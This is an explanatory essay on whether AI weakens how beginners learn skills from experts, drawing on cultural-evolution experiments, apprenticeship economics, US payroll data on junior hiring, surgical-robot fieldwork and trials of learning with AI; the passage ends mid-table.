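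In the 1820s an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of north-western Greenland killed many of the older people who knew most, and the survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows, or the leister, a pronged fishing spear. They went without until the 1860s, when Inuit from the Baffin Island area reached them and taught them again. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich have used the story as an example of how a small group can lose skills it badly needs. Here, though, the skills were lost because the experts died before passing them on, rather than through the generations of imperfect copying that drive the treadmill. The group recovered them quickly once it met people who still had them.

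### Group size in the laboratory

In experiments, researchers can track a skill as it passes from one group to the next and control how many others each learner sees. Five experiments bear on the dispute: Derex and colleagues (2013), Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014), Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), Caldwell and Millen (2010), and the paper-plane study by Fay and colleagues.

| Experiment | Task | Sizes compared | Result |
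|---|---|---|---|
| Derex and colleagues | Drawing an arrowhead (simple) or a fishing net (complex) on a computer | Groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 | Larger groups were likelier to keep the net, and to keep both |
| Muthukrishna and colleagues | Image editing and knot tying | 1 or 5 people to learn from | Five gave better results |
| Kempe and Mesoudi | Jigsaw puzzles | 1 or 3 people to learn from | Three gave better results |
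| Caldwell and Millen | Paper planes | 1, 2 or 3 people to learn from | No difference |
| Fay and colleagues | Paper planes | 1, 2 or 4 people to learn from | Planes improved only with one |

The experiment by Derex's team comes closest to the Tasmanian story. Everyone began with demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead and a net. A good net earned more than a good arrowhead, but people were more likely to make mistakes when making a net. Small groups tended to settle for arrowheads and permanently lose the ability to make nets.

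Andersson and Read think chance alone could produce this effect of group size. If each person has a 10% chance of drawing a good net, at least one person succeeds in 19% of groups of two and 81% of groups of sixteen, even if nobody learns from anyone else. They calculate that chance would produce an even stronger effect than the experiment found, and they note that groups of sixteen performed worse than groups of eight. Derex's team replied that they expect group size to work mainly through this kind of chance. Whether the effect comes from chance or learning matters for testing the treadmill model, but it matters less to a group that has lost its net.

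Experiments with paper planes are harder to reconcile with the theory. Caldwell and Millen found no benefit from larger groups. Other researchers blamed the task, suggesting that planes might be so easy to copy that one example is enough, or that good features of different planes might not combine. Fay and colleagues suspected the procedure, because learners in larger groups had less time to look at each plane. They repeated the experiment with 543 students over eight generations, giving learners the same time per plane whatever the size of their group.

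As the theory predicts, planes varied more in the larger groups, and the best plane in the first generation flew further. Yet between the first generation and the last, planes improved by 1.21 metres when learners saw one earlier plane, by a negligible 0.22 metres when they saw two, and not at all when they saw four. Photographs showed that learners who saw more planes copied them less closely. Fay and colleagues think that the flight distances and folding methods of four planes were too much to hold in mind at once.

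Learners in this experiment had to look at every plane, good or bad. In the experiments by Derex's and Muthukrishna's teams, learners could see the scores and go straight to the best example, and most of Muthukrishna's participants did. This difference probably explains much of the conflict between the results. Extra practitioners can hinder learners who have to divide their attention among all of them.

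All five experiments used small groups and tasks far shorter than the years it takes to train a surgeon. Andersson and Read also doubt that the experiments by Muthukrishna's team and by Kempe and Mesoudi test the treadmill, since other processes could produce the same results.

### From islands to specialities

To compare a modern society with these cases, we should count the people learning each skill, not the whole population. In Tasmania, an estimated 800 to 1,000 people were learning a given skill, and a rare surgical or engineering speciality may have fewer learners than that worldwide. Today's learners can travel, telephone and change employers, so a country that has run short of experts can learn from another, as the Polar Inuit did from their visitors. But if every country hands the same work to machines at about the same time, there may be no experts left to learn from.

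Being well connected can also make people's knowledge more alike. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* finds that when many people learn from one source, the effective population can be much smaller than the headcount. The paper borrows this measure from genetics and uses the term "effective population" differently from Henrich, in whose model it helps if everyone copies the same master. A popular teacher or textbook can raise the general level of skill, but because so many people learn the same version, few alternatives remain if it turns out to be wrong.

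Most of the small societies in these studies had no writing or schools, so their losses can't show how well records and formal teaching protect a skill. There is a hint from Tonga, where, according to Henrich and colleagues, weavers began to reconstruct the lost technique from an old, tattered specimen in a museum collection. The same group notes that larger modern cities produce more patents and inventors, and takes this as a sign that some know-how still isn't passed on in writing. But that evidence is about invention, and is little help in judging whether small cities lose skills.

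As Vaesen's group argued, a community short of good practitioners can respond by practising more. AI may weaken this protection more than any other, because people have fewer chances to practise when a machine does the work. A speciality with few learners who do all the hard parts themselves might therefore retain its skills better than a larger one whose learners mostly supervise a machine.

Specialists become very good by concentrating on one thing, but each speciality then has fewer people to pass it on. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* suggests that dividing a population into specialised guilds might allow a more complex culture but make parts of that culture more likely to be lost. Henrich and colleagues give an example from the ancient Levant. In both the fifth and third millennia BCE, a very small number of potters there used a wheel technique that was more efficient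 than ordinary hand-making, but they worked only for an elite. Both times, upheavals brought down the elite, and the technique disappeared with its makers. It lasted only later, once enough potters were using it.

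## Why would experts train beginners whose work a machine can do?

In the treadmill model, the best practitioner lets everyone watch and asks for nothing in return. Real experts usually want something, because teaching takes time and a well-trained beginner may become a competitor. Most beginners have little money, and they can't easily borrow against a skill they don't have yet, because a lender can't repossess a skill. So they do simple jobs for less than the jobs are worth, and the expert teaches them in exchange.

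This bargain also solves a problem for employers that the economist Gary Becker identified. A firm that pays to teach general skills may lose its money when a rival hires the person it trained. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, describes how law firms avoid this loss. A firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, so it recovers the cost of training before the associate can leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income but still risks losing the associate.

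### How preindustrial trades organised the bargain

Master craftsmen in preindustrial Europe both made goods and trained new craftsmen, according to *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr, 2018). Apprentices began by making deliveries, cleaning and guarding the shop. Masters trusted them with expensive materials and valued customers only later.

Some families also paid a fee at the start. In London, 74% of engravers' apprentices paid one, but only 17% of blacksmiths' apprentices did. The fee rarely covered the full cost of training, food and lodging, and the apprentice's labour made up the rest. More labour could also reduce or replace the fee. In seventeenth-century Vienna, an apprentice without money could agree to serve longer. In eighteenth-century Augsburg, a big, strong man often paid nothing, while a small, weak one had to pay more.

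The difficulty is that either side can cheat. Apprentices can't judge the teaching until it is over, and a court can't easily tell whether a master taught properly. A master could therefore take the labour and teach nothing. De la Croix and colleagues argue that the way a society dealt with this problem determined how fast good techniques spread. They compare four arrangements:

- In a family, children learn only from a parent, who has reasons of their own to teach them well.
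- In a clan, relatives teach one another's children and punish any member who cheats.
- In a guild, the masters of a trade enforce training contracts, but they also limit the number of apprentices to keep their own incomes up.
- In a market, courts enforce the contracts and nobody can restrict entry.

In their model, each apprentice learns from *m* masters and keeps the best technique. The apprentice then tries a new idea, which may or may not be better. If the masters are chosen at random from the trade, knowledge grows each generation by a factor of *m* + ν, where ν (nu) measures how good new ideas are compared with existing ones. With only one master, all progress comes from new ideas. A second master helps only if that master knows something the first doesn't. This is unlikely in a clan, because the masters all learned from the same elders.

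| Arrangement | Masters per apprentice | Productivity growth per 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 1.00 | 0.29% |
| Clan | 1.06 | 0.30% |
| Guild | 1.06 | 2.14% |
| Market | 1.08 | 2.87% |

De la Croix and colleagues set the cost of training so that apprentices in clans and guilds would have the same number of masters. The guild's sevenfold advantage therefore comes entirely from the greater variety in what its masters know. This advantage arises even though apprentices have an average of 1.06 masters, which means that only about one in seventeen has a second master.

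European apprentices often learned from strangers. In seventeenth-century London, only 7% to 28% trained with a relative. Many newly trained craftsmen then worked as journeymen in other towns, where they learned local methods and taught their own. In China, by contrast, training mostly stayed within the clan.

De la Croix and colleagues think this helps explain why productivity grew faster in Western Europe than in China after about the year 1000. But estimates of the gap range from 2.4 to 7.4 percentage points per 25 years, depending on the period and the data, and nobody has direct figures for the number of masters per apprentice. The model shows only that the effect could have been large enough to help explain the gap.

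Historians also disagree about guilds. Some credit them with making training contracts work. Critics such as Sheilagh Ogilvie point out that after 1600 technology advanced fastest in the Netherlands and Britain, where guilds were relatively weak. The model is consistent with both views, because guilds can spread techniques faster than clans where courts are weak, but they do worse than markets where courts are strong.

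All four arrangements rely on the apprentice doing useful work. In the model's main example, an apprentice produces about a third as much as an adult, and the master keeps that output.

### What AI does to the bargain

Garicano and the economist Luis Rayo have modelled what happens when AI takes over the useful part of a beginner's work. They start from their earlier model in *Relational knowledge transfers* (2017), in which the beginner has no money and can leave at any time. An expert who taught everything on the first day would get no labour in return, so the expert teaches gradually. Garicano and Rayo found that the most profitable plan for the expert is to give the beginner enough free training to produce about 37% of a fully trained person's output (1/e, where e is Euler's number), then provide the rest in exchange for labour.

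A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained person produces *V* a year, and both sides discount future income at a rate *r*. The beginner works unpaid but could leave and earn a living with what they have learned so far. To keep them, the expert has to make waiting for more knowledge as good as leaving now. According to Garicano and Rayo's 2013 version of the paper, this requires the value of the beginner's knowledge to grow at the rate *r*. A beginner who reaches *V* after *T* years must therefore start at *V*e^(−*rT*).

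The beginner's output then grows at exactly the rate at which the expert discounts it, so every year of labour is worth the same to the expert today. Over the whole period,

expert's profit = *T* × *V*e^(−*rT*)

Longer training gives the expert more years of labour, but from a beginner who starts out less productive. The expert's profit is highest when the length of training, *T*, is 1/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate. The beginner's starting productivity is then *V*/e. At a discount rate of 10% a year, training lasts ten years.

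Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add an AI system that does the easier work. Beginners are no use to the expert until they can do better than the AI, but the AI may also make a fully trained graduate more productive. The effect on the expert's profit from training depends on the expertise leverage ratio, the value of a graduate working with AI divided by the output of the AI alone. Their revised version compares the graduate with a beginner who knows just enough to outperform the AI, which gives nearly the same number in a simple example. Training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the expert as it was before AI if the ratio is above e, but not if it is below e.

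Suppose a graduate with AI produces work worth 300 a year, three times the 100 that the AI produces alone. The expert's best plan is to start the beginner at an output of 300/e, or about 110, which is already more than the AI can do. The AI has only taken over work that the expert was going to teach for free, so the length of training doesn't change.

Now suppose the AI alone produces 150, so the ratio is 2. A beginner who can produce 110 is worth nothing to the expert. The expert has to give away enough training to bring the beginner up to 150, and can exchange only the training from 150 to 300 for labour. The table continues the example with the same simplified formula and a 10% discount rate.

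| Graduate with AI | AI alone | Ratio | Length of training | Expert's profit, compared with the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 3 | 10 years | 100% |
| 300 | 150 | 2 | 6.9 years | 94% |
| 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 4.1 years | 73% |
| 300 | 270 | 1.1 | 1.1 years | 26% |

As the ratio drops below e, the expert's profit falls only slightly at first. At a ratio of 2, the expert loses only 6% of the profit, and would still be better off than before AI if a graduate used to be worth less than about 283. Losses become serious only when the AI can do nearly everything a graduate can. If taking on a beginner also costs money, experts will stop doing it some time before that.

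Shorter training isn't necessarily bad for passing on skills either. In the 2017 model, experts teach more slowly than they could so that they get more labour from beginners. AI that made slow teaching less profitable would lead experts to pass on skills faster, as long as they still took beginners.

Rayo describes the outcome as a race between a rising floor, which is what AI can do alone, and a rising ceiling, which is what a trained person can do with it. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), a firm could assess its position by tracking both. But today's figures may not help much, because AI will be very different by the time someone who starts a ten-year training now finishes it. The firm would need to forecast the ratio of ceiling to floor.

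### When beginners end up with weaker teachers

Garicano and Rayo study one expert and one beginner. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies a whole economy in which the best experts can each take on only a few beginners. In such an economy, AI can slow the spread of skill even if every beginner still has a job.

People in this model live for two periods, first as beginners and then as experts. Each beginner works for one expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill. Every project has a fixed set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by beginners. In Ide's example, an expert needs 1.7 beginners on average. There are as many beginners as experts, so only the best 59% of experts get any, and the others neither produce nor teach. The next generation learns only from these top experts, so skill rises.

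In the long run, output grows each generation by a factor of

(beginners per expert)^θ

where θ (theta) is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of the merely good ones. Ide uses a θ of 0.5, which gives growth of about 30% a generation. Now machines take over more of the tasks, and each expert needs only 1.2 beginners. Growth drops to about 10%.

No beginner has lost a job, but the best experts now train fewer people, and weaker experts who previously trained nobody take the rest. About 29 of every 100 beginners now learn from someone who would not have been teaching before. These beginners become weaker experts themselves and pass on less to the people they train.

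In this example, machines are twice as productive as beginners, and more experts are now working. Output therefore goes up at first, but the gain doesn't last.

| Generations after the change | Output, compared with no change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | about the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't a forecast. Versions of the paper from 2025 included estimates of the effect on growth, but the abstract and main text of the June 2026 version give no estimate for the United States. The paper now supports a claim about the direction of the effect under certain conditions, but not about its size.

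In Ide's model, a place with a top expert is so valuable that beginners would pay to keep it, but they have no money. They can accept a lower wage, but it can't go below zero. The best experts therefore have more applicants than places and can't charge what a place is worth. When these experts decide whether to replace a beginner with a machine, they ignore part of what the beginner would have gained. If people care enough about future income, the economy can end up worse off than if nobody had adopted the machine. Ide points to firms such as McKinsey, which accepts 0.6% of applicants, as a sign that such places are scarce, but acknowledges that these firms also select for ability.

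The result could reverse if machines save each expert enough time to run more projects and take on more beginners in total. In the example, each project needs 29% fewer beginners, so an expert would have to run at least 42% more projects to teach as many people as before.

If the time an expert spends on supervision adds up task by task, Ide's formula implies that teams can't grow. Even machines that needed no supervision would free only enough of the expert's time to replace the beginners they displaced. Teams grow only if the machines are much more productive than beginners and handing over tasks saves more than a proportional share of the expert's time. The saving might be that large if experts now spend much of their day coordinating beginners with one another.

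New kinds of work for beginners would also help. Spreadsheets replaced the arithmetic done by clerical staff, but they created work for junior analysts, who tidied data and checked formulas.

Ide's main model leaves out the imperfect copying that can make skill decline in Henrich's, so skill can grow more slowly but never declines. Long-run growth also depends on there always being a few experts far ahead of the rest. Otherwise it fades away, with or without AI. In an extension where experts have limited attention, beginners may learn more from an expert who has fewer of them to teach.

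There is some evidence that a person's first workplace has lasting effects. Ide cites a 2006 study by Oyer, which found that economists who finished their training when jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions and that their research suffered for years. A study in Spain found that people whose first employer was large went on to earn more. Neither study is about AI. For AI there are only anecdotes about graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, and the employment data on young workers don't show whom they are learning from.

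### Is the simple work also the lesson?

Models of training differ on whether beginners learn from the simple work they do. In Garicano and Rayo's model, the work only compensates the expert for teaching them. In Ide's main model, beginners learn by working beside the expert, whatever the task. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) assume that junior tasks themselves provide the experience people need for senior ones.

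When a machine takes over a beginner's work, what could replace that work depends on whether it was also teaching the beginner. An aspiring chef who shucks oysters all day soon has little left to learn from it. If a machine shucks them, the chef needs something else to offer in exchange for training. But a junior lawyer who reads hundreds of contracts may be learning what a bad clause looks like. If a machine reads them, paying the firm to keep the lawyer would save the job but wouldn't replace the practice.

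Most trades probably mix tasks that are connected with the knowledge an apprentice is acquiring and tasks that are not. Preindustrial apprentices learned little about metalwork from sweeping the floor, but sweeping kept them in the workshop, where they learned by "stealing with their eyes", a phrase de la Croix and colleagues take from the historian Steffens. Fudenberg and Rayo's model in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (2019) allows for both kinds of task. In exchange for training, apprentices in the model accept low wages and work harder than is efficient.

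Being near experts seems to help beginners learn. Ide describes a 2026 study by Emanuel and colleagues that used office closures and a later return to the office to examine this among software engineers at a large American company. Younger engineers received more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code. This fits what Collins found among laser builders. It also suggests that a chore can be worth keeping if it brings beginners and experts together.

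In another extension of Ide's model, some tasks teach beginners nothing. Automating these tasks does not harm the transmission of skills, and may help it if experts gain time to train more beginners. The number of junior tasks that AI takes over is therefore a poor measure of how much it harms transmission. A firm would need to know which of those tasks expose beginners to an expert's judgement or make them exercise their own.

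### Other ways to pay and other teachers

Labour has never been the only way to pay for training. Parents teach their children without charging, and the families of most engravers' apprentices in London paid cash. Governments already lend to university students without collateral. Rayo suggests similar loans or grants for apprentices, or contracts under which people work for lower pay after their training. These contracts bring back Becker's problem, because the firm has to stop workers leaving once they are fully trained.

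Charging fees also changes who can learn. De la Croix and colleagues report that apprentices whose parents couldn't afford the fee sometimes ended up with masters who did inferior work. If AI makes beginners' labour worthless and fees take its place, the skill may survive, but fewer people will be able to learn it from a good teacher, which shrinks the effective population in the treadmill model. Taxpayers could prevent this by subsidising the fees.

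Garicano and Rayo both want universities to make students immediately more useful than AI alone. This would spare firms the least profitable part of training. But in the simplified calculation above, the expert would also have less training to offer in exchange for labour. If the AI produces 150, the expert's profit is 22% lower when students arrive able to produce 200 than when they arrive able to produce 150. Better schooling therefore makes firms more willing to train people only if it saves them more in early teaching than they lose in profit.

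Schools also have trouble teaching tacit knowledge. Before the middle of the nineteenth century, people had few ways to learn a productive skill except on the job. Printed books were common long before then, but de la Croix and colleagues think books played only a limited part in training craftsmen.

AI might do better than books, since it can offer endless examples and answer questions. Ide raises this possibility but leaves it out of the model. Including it would change the result completely, because the slowdown happens only when the best experts can train too few beginners, and an AI system that could pass on their skill could train everyone. Beginners would still have to want to learn, though, and in a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, AI can weaken that motive too.

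## Are fewer beginners now working beside experts?

If AI is weakening the bargain between experts and beginners, employers should be hiring fewer beginners for work that AI can do. US employers are hiring fewer, but researchers disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI. The best evidence on whether beginners who are still hired learn from experts comes from fieldwork in hospitals, most of it done before generative AI.

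### Young workers on American payrolls

The most recent figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divided them into five groups. They compared workers of different ages after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

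Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed jobs grew by about 10%. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, so there is no sign of general job losses.

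The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs haven't been leaving or losing them more often than other young workers. The drop in hiring may be worse for passing on skills than layoffs would be, because someone who never gets a first job in a trade doesn't begin to learn it.

The decline is steepest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this using Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude, which distinguish between handing over a task and working on it with the model. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on handing over tasks had about 10% lower employment growth among the youngest workers. Working with the model had no clear effect on employment in that group and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

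Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which new graduates have, and makes tacit knowledge more valuable. Entry-level employment did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the pattern for beginners is no longer statistically significant when the analysis adjusts for how many people in each occupation have degrees.

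This fall is still modest if we treat it as a loss of learners. In the treadmill model, losing 11% of learners reduces a skill's gain per generation by 0.12β, about a sixth of the reduction from halving the number of learners. Only a skill already near its threshold would start to decline.

### Firms that adopted AI

ADP's data don't identify firms, so they can't show whether the firms cutting back on beginners are the ones using AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) examined this using LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from 281,111 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, when their data end, 10,433 firms had done so.

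Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing. The junior decline was largest in the occupations most exposed to AI, and again came mainly from reduced hiring. Juniors already at these firms left less often than before and were promoted slightly more often.

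Hosseini and Lichtinger also examined which tasks the advertisements mentioned. Tasks that AI can do became rarer in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs but not senior ones, although the result for junior jobs was only marginally significant. They found no sign that work once typical of senior jobs was moving into junior ones. If AI were freeing beginners from chores so that they could start harder work sooner, some of that work should have appeared in the junior advertisements.

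Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month placed their first advertisement of this kind, so most adopters had not yet done so when their junior employment started to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over the work soon. If those expectations were too high, the decline could prove temporary. But something other than AI may also have affected firms of this type. Adopters were about five times as large as other firms on average, and 24% of them were in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms.

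Another test tracks junior employment relative to the date of each firm's first advertisement for an AI specialist. Junior employment begins to fall about two quarters after that date and is 8% lower after eight quarters, with no significant difference beforehand. A shock that hit every firm at once can't easily produce this pattern. But a firm planning to employ fewer juniors might advertise for an AI specialist as part of the same plan.

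The comparison also can't show how many beginners the country has lost overall, because some whom adopters didn't hire may have found similar work elsewhere.

### Interest rates, overhiring and remote work

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks interest rates explain much of the decline. Harker (2026), in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, points out that advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March 2022, the month the Federal Reserve began raising rates and eight months before ChatGPT was released. Harker cites an analysis of 238 million job postings by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who also tied the fall to higher rates. According to the Economic Policy Institute, unemployment rose at a similar pace among young people without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI.

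Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Adjustment | Gap at firms tracked since 2018 | Gap at firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
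| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them include construction, which has little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates came down. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the same explanation differently and found no evidence that junior employment at firms that adopted AI is unusually sensitive to interest rates.

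Overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, followed by a halt, would explain little of the gap, which is almost the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. But exposed occupations of all kinds boomed in the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, which had been undone by about November 2022. The boom doesn't explain the other 17. Frank and colleagues, whom the payroll study cites, found that AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT.

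The dispute over remote work is harder to settle. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as the payroll data allowed, and the link remained. The two groups may disagree because they used different data and defined junior workers differently. If remote work is the main cause, it still makes skills harder to pass on, because beginners who work from home have fewer chances to watch an expert.

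Adjusting for education reduces the gap most, but the reason is unclear. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that people acquire in higher education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can't easily separate these possibilities, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. After all three adjustments, the estimate of the remaining gap is too imprecise to rule out zero.

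It is also unclear how well the ADP firms represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the exposed jobs. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference between the sources. Using government administrative records, Tucker found a pattern by age and industry similar to that in the payroll data.

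Several researchers have found no widespread fall in employment in AI-exposed jobs. The effect on beginners could still be large, because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample. There is good evidence that large American employers have cut back on hiring young people into exposed office work. AI is probably one of the causes, but nobody has convincingly measured how much it contributed.

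### How surgeons stopped needing their trainees

When American hospitals bought surgical robots, their residents (surgeons in training) kept their jobs and their places in the operating room but lost much of their practice. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, spent more than two years finding out how this happened. The research involved watching hundreds of operations at five hospitals and interviewing surgeons and residents at another 13 (Beane 2018, *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*).

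In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs a second pair of hands inside the patient for most of the work. A resident provides them and gradually takes on harder parts of the operation. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a senior resident who leads a delicate prostate operation under the surgeon's guidance, then closes the patient, letting a more junior resident sew the last stitches.

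A surgeon controls all four arms of the da Vinci robot from a console about 15 feet from the patient. The robot does nothing on its own, but it lets one person do the whole operation. The surgeon knows that a resident would be slower and make more mistakes. In Beane's account, a resident was lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour robotic procedure, and spent the rest watching from a second console or clearing away smoke and fluid at the bedside. Beane told the university's news service, in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice".

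The practice they got was also worse. Surgeons often corrected residents in front of everyone and could take back control by tapping a screen. In open surgery, a resident who makes a mistake usually goes on working, but one resident told Beane that on the robot it was "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap". A senior surgeon said that graduates of leading programmes had only watched, and that "watching a movie doesn't make you an actor". Most residents struggled to learn robotic surgery, but they all finished their training with the legal right to perform it.

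A few residents did become good at robotic surgery, by methods that Beane calls "shadow learning" because they went against the profession's norms and nobody discussed them openly. Some began to specialise in it in medical school, which weakened their general training. Others spent long hours practising on simulators and watching recorded operations. Beane told Daily Nexus (2019), a student newspaper, that some of them were obsessive about getting the high score.

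Many also looked for chances to operate with little supervision. Urology residents learned from some of the most experienced robotic surgeons, and they rotated into departments where the senior surgeons knew the robot less well. Those surgeons assumed the residents had trained with the best, so they let them do more and sometimes asked their advice. The surgeons were also less able to notice when the residents' work was poor.

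These methods worked for the people who used them but did little for the profession. Once senior surgeons saw that a resident could operate well, they gave that resident more time at the console, which left less for the others. The successful residents had also become narrow specialists, though most were heading for jobs that needed general surgeons.

Other hospitals have done better. *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024) used the robot's logs to measure who was operating in 66 cases at a training programme in Cincinnati. Senior residents were typically in control for 51% to 75% of the operating time, more than the surgeons had estimated before the study. Residents in their second and third years typically had 25% or less. The most common operation was a hernia repair, and residents chose which cases to report, so these figures may make the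 programme look better than it is. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* covers more dangerous lung operations, in which senior trainees did only 15% or 23% of the work, depending on the measure.

The robot therefore makes it possible to leave trainees out, but hospitals decide whether to do so. *Experience matters for robotic assistance* found that robotic operations at one institution took about 27 minutes longer when a junior resident was present. Practice also differs between specialities. In an Italian survey, *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, 46% of trainees and young surgeons in general surgery said that experienced colleagues didn't teach robotics adequately, compared with 14% in urology.

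Robots can even bring beginners and experts closer together. In a talk that Amara has transcribed, Beane gives the example of bomb disposal. A technician used to walk up to the bomb while a junior officer watched from hundreds of feet away. Now both sit in an armoured truck, where one controls the robot and the other guides the work aloud, and trainees learn better than before.

### When the expert is learning too

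Beane found a similar separation in an investment bank that Callen Anthony of New York University had studied. Senior partners used algorithms to help value companies, while junior analysts only pulled the raw reports and passed them on. This saved the partners time and kept beginners away from work where mistakes were expensive. One group did the analysis together instead. They worked more slowly and made more errors, but the juniors learned how to value a company. The group also discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

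New tools also put senior people in an awkward position, because others expect them to be experts already. Beane and Anthony's *Inverted Apprenticeship* compares how senior surgeons and bankers dealt with this. They were too busy for long formal training and didn't want anyone to see them needing it, so they learned through their work with juniors. They did this in four ways, all of which protected or improved their standing, though some seniors learned much more than others. Most of the four made it harder for the juniors to learn, so a beginner can work beside an expert and still learn little.

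### What would show who learns from whom?

Payroll records would not have shown any of this, because the residents and analysts were still employed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like frequent data on every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. That would show whether the missing beginners have moved to smaller firms, where, based on Ide's model, they may have weaker teachers, but it still wouldn't show who was teaching them.

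Counts of formal apprentices also don't show whether fewer beginners are working beside experts. A registered apprenticeship in the United States combines paid work and mentoring with at least 144 hours of instruction, and leads to a recognised credential. Junior programmers and lawyers mostly learn in ordinary jobs, so the number of registered apprentices could rise even as these juniors lost their teachers. Employers seldom track this informal learning. In a 2011 Accenture survey that Beane cites, only one worker in five had learned a new job skill through formal training in the previous five years.

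The robot's logs are closer to what is needed because they record how long each person operated. Yoder and colleagues point out that time alone can mislead, since a slow resident may spend half the operation on one easy step. Other trades have comparable records. Software companies can see who reviewed a beginner's code, and law firms' time sheets show which partner and which associate worked on a case.

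To find out whether skills are failing to pass from experts to beginners, researchers would need to follow the same beginners for years and record which experts each beginner worked with, how much of the difficult work the beginner did, and how well the beginner later performed without help. A hospital with a surgical robot could start now by combining its console logs with regular tests in which residents operate unassisted.

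## Do beginners who work with AI still learn the skill?

Surgical robots reduced residents' practice by letting the surgeon operate alone. AI can reduce practice more directly, by doing the beginner's task. Researchers have tested the effect in randomised trials, most of which measure what people can do afterwards without the AI. People who have AI do the work generally learn less than people who do it themselves, but those who get hints or explanations often learn as much, and sometimes more. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies in November that were designed to isolate the effect of generative AI in education, up from 20 in March.

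### When the AI will do the whole task

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half were allowed to use GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged about 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

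The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. A typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for a developer with AI. Some of those errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works, so developers with AI missed some useful practice.

The best-known school trial had a similar result. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to the science news site PsyPost. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All then took a test without AI. The public broadcaster KQED reports the results relative to the pupils who had no AI.

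| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Later test score |
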